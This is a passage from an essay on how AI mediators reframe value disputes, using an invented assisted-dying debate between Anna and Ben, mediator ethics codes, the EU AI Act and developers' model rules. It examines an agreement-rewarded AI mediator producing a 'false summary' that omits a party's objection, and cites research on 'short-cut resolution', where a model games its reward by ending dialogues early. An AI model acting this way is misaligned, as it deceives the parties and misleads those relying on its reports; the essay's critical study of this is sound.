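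Patients and doctors can't opt out of the criminal law so easily, and most of them took no part in Anna and Ben's conversation. Even if Anna and Ben accept the open offer and decide never to return to the subject of doctors, they can set aside only their own objections. In a private dispute, it is usually enough for the parties to know what they left out, but anyone who uses the result of a public one needs to know too. Otherwise, the committee may take Anna and Ben's silence about doctors for agreement.

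The record also matters after the decision. Gutmann and Thompson think that a democratic decision should remain open to challenge, and that the reasons people gave for it help later critics. The American government justified the invasion of Iraq partly by claims about weapons of mass destruction, so its critics had something definite to dispute afterwards. If Parliament passes the assisted dying bill and the record shows that it considered and rejected Ben's objection, his side can argue that the rejection was wrong. But if the record describes the public as divided only about safeguards, his side will first have to prove that their objection existed.

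Some disputes outside politics are not private, because they affect people who take no part in them. If the sisters were arguing about whether to move their father into a care home, he would have to live with the result, and they could not agree on his behalf to leave out his objections.

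## What would acceptable reframing look like in practice?

Writing about human mediators in *Trick or Treat*, Coben and Love (2010) argue that every helpful thing a mediator does is manipulative in the harmless sense of handling people skilfully. They use two tests to tell when a move is manipulative in the bad sense. It should support the parties' self-determination, for example by helping them understand the stakes, what the other side is saying and what their options are, and it should be free of trickery. The more a mediator hides a move, the more suspicious they are of it.

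On this approach, it is fine to serve coffee because warm drinks inspire warm thoughts, since everyone can see the coffee, but not to hide a half-second message about generosity in a slide show of seascapes. A mediator shouldn't delay lunch to wear people down, but the delay is probably acceptable if the parties know about it and want a deadline to push them.

Coben and Love give an example of reframing in which divorcing parents are arguing about custody and visitation rights, and the mediator calls both issues "parenting arrangements". They think careful relabelling like this seems benign as long as the mediator does it with both sides. But they worry that such moves will affect people who have been through many mediations less than first-time participants, so they suggest that mediators describe what they are doing.

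"Parenting arrangements" also has the advantage of covering more than "custody" does. A father who wants the children to live with him can still say so under that heading. "Safeguards" covers less than the assisted dying bill, and Ben can't use it to explain his view of doctors without seeming to change the subject. A mediator could therefore check a new label by asking whether each party's main claim still fits under it.

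Coben and Love also warn mediators not to assume that openness makes a technique less effective. People tend to value a proposal less when it comes from their opponent, so a mediator may be tempted to present the opponent's idea as her own. She could instead ask the party whether they would think differently of the idea if it had come from her. They offer no data for this advice, but most experiments on default options found that disclosing the default did little to weaken its effect.

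### What the professional codes require

The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, is the best-known American code. Its first standard is self-determination, which means that each party makes "free and informed choices as to process and outcome". What to discuss is a choice about process, so when the mediator silently selects the topic, it makes a choice for Ben that he was entitled to share in. The Standards let a mediator balance self-determination against the duty to run a good process, so a mediator may propose an order of topics, but the parties need to know enough to object.

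Under the same code, mediators must not undermine the parties' self-determination to get a higher settlement rate, and they must not knowingly misrepresent a material fact. They should not accept a fee that depends on the result. An AI mediator whose developers reward it for every agreement is in much the same position as a human mediator paid that way. The Standards have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them.

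Lawyers who mediate have a stricter duty to be truthful than lawyers who negotiate for a client. According to the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* (2025), a client's lawyer may exaggerate a little because the other side expects it, but people have no reason to be on their guard with a neutral mediator. When a mediator describes one party's position to the other, she must therefore "avoid any inappropriate gloss". *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* (Waldman, 2026) takes this to mean that mediators should resist using strategic reframing to make a position more persuasive.

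The false summary is a gloss of this kind because it leaves out half of Ben's position when describing it to Anna. The Opinion's examples concern settlement offers and the strength of legal cases, so applying its rule to a moral objection is an extension. But the reason for the rule applies equally to Anna, who has no cause to doubt a neutral mediator's account of what Ben thinks.

Waldman also points out that confidentiality, which helps the parties speak frankly, makes it harder for mediators to discuss particular tactics. An AI mediator's tactics could be easier to discuss if the parties agreed to keep a transcript. Professional bodies have begun to write guidance for such systems. UMass Amherst (2026) announced new advice for judges, lawyers and mediators on using AI in dispute resolution. AFCC, an association of family-court professionals, had subcommittees on technology and self-determination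 when it revised its standards for family mediation.

### Reframing as power

Some critics think that codes like these assume a neutrality no mediator has. Gerami (2009), in *Bridging the Theory-and-Practice Gap*, describes how mediators exercise power through their expertise, their control of the agenda, their reframing and their pressure to settle. A mediator may keep a topic off the agenda because she expects a clash over it, which makes the silent selection a routine technique. Gerami quotes the mediator Bernard Mayer's warning that people may feel patronised or manipulated when a reframing seems emotionally disconnected from what they said.

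Gerami also draws on Colleen Hanycz's interviews with mediators in Ontario's compulsory mediation programme. One tried hard not to push people towards settlement because they considered it an abuse of the position. Another said of getting a deal, "whatever works, you do it". A third thought the parties sometimes had no idea what was good for them, and used power to get them a settlement, which this mediator saw as the only good outcome. These interviews can't show how common each attitude is, but they show that a human mediator can be as single-minded about agreement as any model trained to produce it.

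A few mediators openly defend deception. *Reframing in Conflict Mediation* (Anam and Satris, 2019) reports Robert Benjamin's argument that logic and reason are unlikely to move people out of their positions in complicated disputes, so a mediator may have to deceive them to make room for a more productive view. Even if Benjamin is right about logic, deception isn't necessarily the only alternative. In one of the paper's examples, a union negotiator says that all the members are highly skilled and deserve more pay. The mediator asks whether that is true of every member, and the negotiator replies that it is really about the mechanics and technicians. The negotiator narrowed the dispute in response to the question, and could have refused to.

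Imperati and Maser, in *Why Does Anyone Mediate if Mediation Risks Psychological Dissatisfaction* (2014), accept that a mediator who frames proposals "cannot avoid being manipulative", because in the theory of collective choice no method of combining several people's preferences can be guaranteed against manipulation. Their remedy is informed consent, backed by enforced ethical standards. The mediator should explain the different approaches to mediation, say which ones she uses, and let the parties choose.

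Mamo argues in *Unsettling the Self* (2023) that self-determination requires more than an uncoerced settlement, because mediators also shape what kind of participant a person becomes. A mediator who asks people to list their interests and brainstorm trades is inviting them to become problem-solvers. Ben may accept freely and still find no way to raise a principle, since a trade can't satisfy a principle as it could an interest. Mamo proposes that the mediator and the parties work out together how to approach the dispute, which goes further than asking the parties to consent to a method the mediator has already chosen.

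### What mediators have learned from value conflicts

Illes (2021), in *Between a rock and a hard place*, reports interviews with 19 mediators in the Netherlands about disputes in which values mattered more than money or property. Together they described more than 60 techniques and named 15 that might backfire, nine of which some of them were using. Eleven mediators chose a technique by analysing the conflict, while seven chose one that suited their own personality.

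The mediators warned that ordinary bargaining fails in disputes over values because people won't trade away part of a value. But some also avoided exploring values in depth, because they expected people to hold to them more firmly afterwards. Illes concludes that a mediator should address the values in a dispute without dwelling on them too much.

In 12 of the 19 cases, the parties settled on new rules of behaviour, though one of these outcomes was a forecast because the mediation was still going on. Six cases ended in compromise and one in no agreement. In one dispute, a Russian family often had relatives over late into the night, and the noise angered their Dutch neighbours. The Russians agreed to tell the neighbours when visitors were coming, and the Dutch agreed to say when the noise bothered them. This let the Russians go on putting family first and gave the Dutch the courtesy they had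 wanted.

The mediators chose which cases to describe, so they may have left out failures. Anna and Ben also can't settle their dispute this way, because an agreement between them wouldn't change whether the law lets doctors help people die.

The experiments that Illes summarises give mediators some reason to put values aside and some reason to discuss them first. Kouzakova and colleagues (2012) kept the disagreement much the same but played down the values in it and emphasised the interests. Participants then felt less personally involved and saw more common ground. This is direct evidence that reframing can calm a dispute, although people can be mistaken about how much common ground they have, and the false summary would presumably also make them see more. Daniel Druckman and colleagues found that negotiation was easier when the parties had first discussed their conflicting values in a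 workshop. Mediators therefore have no good reason to think that mentioning values must ruin the conversation.

### A better conversation for Anna and Ben

Here is one way the AI mediator could reframe the dispute acceptably. The conversation is invented, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

Before they start, Anna and Ben each write a few sentences about the bill. The mediator then says, "Ben, you oppose it because you think ill people will feel they ought to choose death, and because you think a doctor should never help to end a life. Anna, you think dying people should decide for themselves. The worry about pressure is partly about what would happen under the law, while the other two points are about what is right. Where would you like to begin?" Anna suggests the safeguards. Ben agrees, provided they come back to the doctors, and the mediator promises that they will after twenty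 minutes.

This prevents the problem with the silent selection, where Anna could mistake part of the dispute for all of it. It is also a little fairer than the original open offer, in which the mediator proposed starting with the safeguards. If Anna and Ben couldn't agree on where to begin, the mediator could toss a coin and give each subject equal time.

The mediator then asks each of them about the finding they don't expect. "Ben, suppose we learned that almost nobody had been pressured. Would you support the bill?" He says he would worry less but would still oppose it. "Anna, suppose we learned that one patient in twenty had been pressured. Would you still support it?" She thinks for a while and says she couldn't support this bill in that case. The mediator says, "Then the evidence could change Anna's mind about the bill, but probably not Ben's. Anna, are you still happy to start here?"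 Anna says yes, because she would rather know how often patients are pressured.

This is the threshold test in ordinary language. It prevents a false crux and lets Anna decide whether to take a risk that Ben isn't taking. She could reasonably have asked to discuss doctors first, so that both had something to defend.

Before citing any figures, the mediator describes three patients and asks which of them acted under pressure. Anna counts only the one with a violent son. Ben also counts the one whose daughter was exhausted and the one whose relatives sighed about the fees. Whenever the mediator reports evidence, it gives figures under both definitions, so that it doesn't settle a moral question by choosing one.

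After they have discussed both subjects, the mediator reads out a summary and asks what is missing or wrong. The mediator has described Ben as "uneasy about the role of doctors". Ben says, "I'm not uneasy. I think it's wrong." The mediator changes the sentence and shows him the new version beside what he wrote at the start. This step is meant to catch false summaries, including milder ones that keep the objection but make it sound like a mood. An open question is better than "Is that right?" because people in the choice-blindness experiments often accepted a wrong account of their own views.

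The final statement reads: "We agree that every patient should have an independent advocate, but we disagree about what counts as pressure and whether a doctor may ever help someone to die. Anna would oppose the bill if pressure were common, while Ben would oppose it even if there were none." A parliamentary committee that read this could not mistake Ben for someone who only wants stricter panels. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests a similar format for systems like the Habermas Machine, in which the group reports where it agrees and where it disagrees.

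The conversation still shapes Anna and Ben in the way Mamo describes, because the mediator asks them to think in hypotheticals. Ben might say, "I don't decide what's right by asking how many." The mediator should record that answer and not press him for a number.

Developers could test whether a mediator is skipping steps. *ProMediConv* describes "short-cut resolution", in which a model exploits its reward by ending a dialogue before it has dealt with every party's claims. In the paper's example, the mediator that took this short cut finished in fewer turns and so looked more efficient, but it scored worse on a measure that followed each party separately. In Anna and Ben's case, developers could list every reason each of them gave at the start and check what had happened to it by the end.

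### Systems that report disagreement

Some recent systems already treat disagreement as a result worth reporting. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for policymakers in which several language models play people affected by a proposed policy.

1. The agent builder draws up a list of stakeholders and gives each one a demographic background and a set of values. For the assisted dying bill, it might create a hospice nurse, a patient with motor neurone disease and a disabled campaigner.
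2. The debate engine has them argue under fixed rules. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and a proposal survives only if the system can reconcile the arguments that contradict it. If they can't agree, the engine describes the disagreement.
3. The report engine assesses the outcome of each position from the standpoint of several value systems, such as different ethical traditions or the United Nations' development goals.

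Mayoral-Macau and colleagues call non-convergence, meaning a failure to agree, a "first-class explainable output". The system is designed to show the policymaker who disagrees and why, rather than hide the disagreement behind a single recommendation. A committee could use it to find objections that its own consultation missed. But the stakeholders are simulated, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the results are not a consultation with the population. They report no evaluation of how well the system works.

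In the debate engine, an agent that leaves an objection unanswered concedes it. This rule keeps a simulated debate tidy, but it would be dangerous in a conversation between real people. Ben might leave an objection unanswered because he is tired or polite, and a mediator that counted his silence as a concession would also produce the false summary.

Simulated debates can also lose facts and make positions more alike, as discussion among language models did in *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). If this happened in KITA AI, the system could report a consensus that existed only because the nurse and the campaigner had started to sound like each other. *EJAI* (2026), a system for disputes about data centres, has a safeguard against this. It gives two simulated people the same evidence, lets the second respond to the first, and sets out their exchange in a table. The researchers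 then measure whether the two positions have become the same.

It is safer to let real participants write the conclusions themselves. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes AI that finds agreement among people's stated positions from AI that writes a consensus statement for them, and recommends that AI never draw conclusions on participants' behalf. By this standard, even the careful mediator goes a little too far when it drafts the summary, though Anna and Ben can rewrite it.

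### What AI developers tell their models

A company that builds a mediator will probably use a general-purpose model from a large developer, and some of those developers publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Claude may choose what to emphasise out of kindness, but it must not create a false impression, even through selective emphasis or technically true statements.

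The false summary plainly breaks these rules. The silent selection breaks them if the emphasis on safeguards leads Anna to think they are all Ben cares about. Anthropic also lets companies that use Claude restrict it to certain topics, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't tell them why. A company could therefore keep the question about doctors out of the conversation, but Claude should tell Ben that it can't discuss that question there.

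In the 2025 versions of its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, for example through selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. By default, a model also shouldn't deliberately withhold information that would materially change what the user believes to be true. The words "of their own" may leave a gap, because the company running the mediator, rather than the model, could be the one that wants a high agreement rate.

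These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, but they do not show that a model will behave that way after another company has trained or instructed it to produce agreements. Ben can still cite them as a definite standard in a complaint, and the open offer fits them better than the other two versions do.

### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if other conditions are also met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, though nobody has to intend the harm. The ban has applied since 2 February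 2025. The European Commission published guidelines that month that exclude lawful persuasion from the ban.

The ban doesn't cover the open offer, because the offer isn't deceptive. The silent selection would be hard to bring under the ban, because Ben can see what the mediator is asking and can raise the other subject himself. The false summary comes closest to being banned. It is a deceptive technique if the system uses it to mislead, it impairs Ben's ability to make an informed decision, and it may lead him to sign something he would otherwise have refused. But signing a joint statement about a bill probably doesn't cause significant harm. A false summary could cause such harm in a dispute about money or care, for example if it led a frightened woman to accept a settlement that left her without a home.

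The Act also has a high-risk category, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. It also includes systems used similarly in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside court) when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An AI that evaluates a tenant's claim and proposes a binding settlement might qualify, but one that helps two citizens discuss a bill almost certainly would not.

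The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus on AI would have postponed them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists the Omnibus as amending the Act, so a company planning a mediator should work from the amended timetable.

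Anna and Ben's conversation in England would normally fall outside the Act, though a company selling the same mediator in Ireland would have to comply. Even there, the ban's harm threshold would exclude most misleading summaries. Mediators' codes and developers' rules are stricter about honesty than the Act, but harder to enforce.

### What the extra honesty costs

Naming a value conflict might inflame it. The Dutch mediators feared this, and in the Kouzakova experiment people got on better when the researchers played the values down. Moral arguments also made people less willing to compromise in the experiments on hiring algorithms. A mediator should take this risk seriously, but in the careful version the mediator only mentions Ben's principle in one sentence and lets him postpone it, rather than spending an hour exploring what it means to him. Ben has also already stated the objection,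 so leaving it out wouldn't hide it from Anna.

A mediator can also name a disagreement calmly. In the dispute over the basketball jersey, Hale and Gratch found that the average score for negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. Their disputants weren't arguing about deep values, so the effect might be weaker for Anna and Ben. If even one sentence about doctors starts a shouting match, the mediator can talk to them separately for a while, as human mediators often do. It would still need to tell each of them accurately what the other thinks.

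Repeated checks are also tiresome, and someone who has to confirm every paraphrase will soon do so without reading them. In the revised conversation, the mediator needs to check only four things: where to begin, what would change each person's mind, what counts as pressure, and what the summary has left out. It should repeat a check only when something has changed, for instance if Anna hears that the rate is 5% and says she supports the bill after all. One question may be enough for a small dispute, such as two flatmates arguing about whether it is wrong to waste food.

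Some people want a settlement and don't care about being understood. The Model Standards protect them too, because self-determination includes the choice of process. If the sisters who own the café say at the start that they only want to agree on a menu, the mediator should help them do that and leave the ethics of meat alone. The sisters have to make that choice themselves, though, and the mediator shouldn't infer it from how tired they look. If the result will affect other people, the mediator can still keep the conversation short, but the statement should mention the moral question the parties decided not to discuss.

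An honest mediator may produce fewer agreements, which would make it look less effective in its developer's marketing. But Anna and Ben lose only the statement about the 2% limit, which Ben never had a reason to sign.
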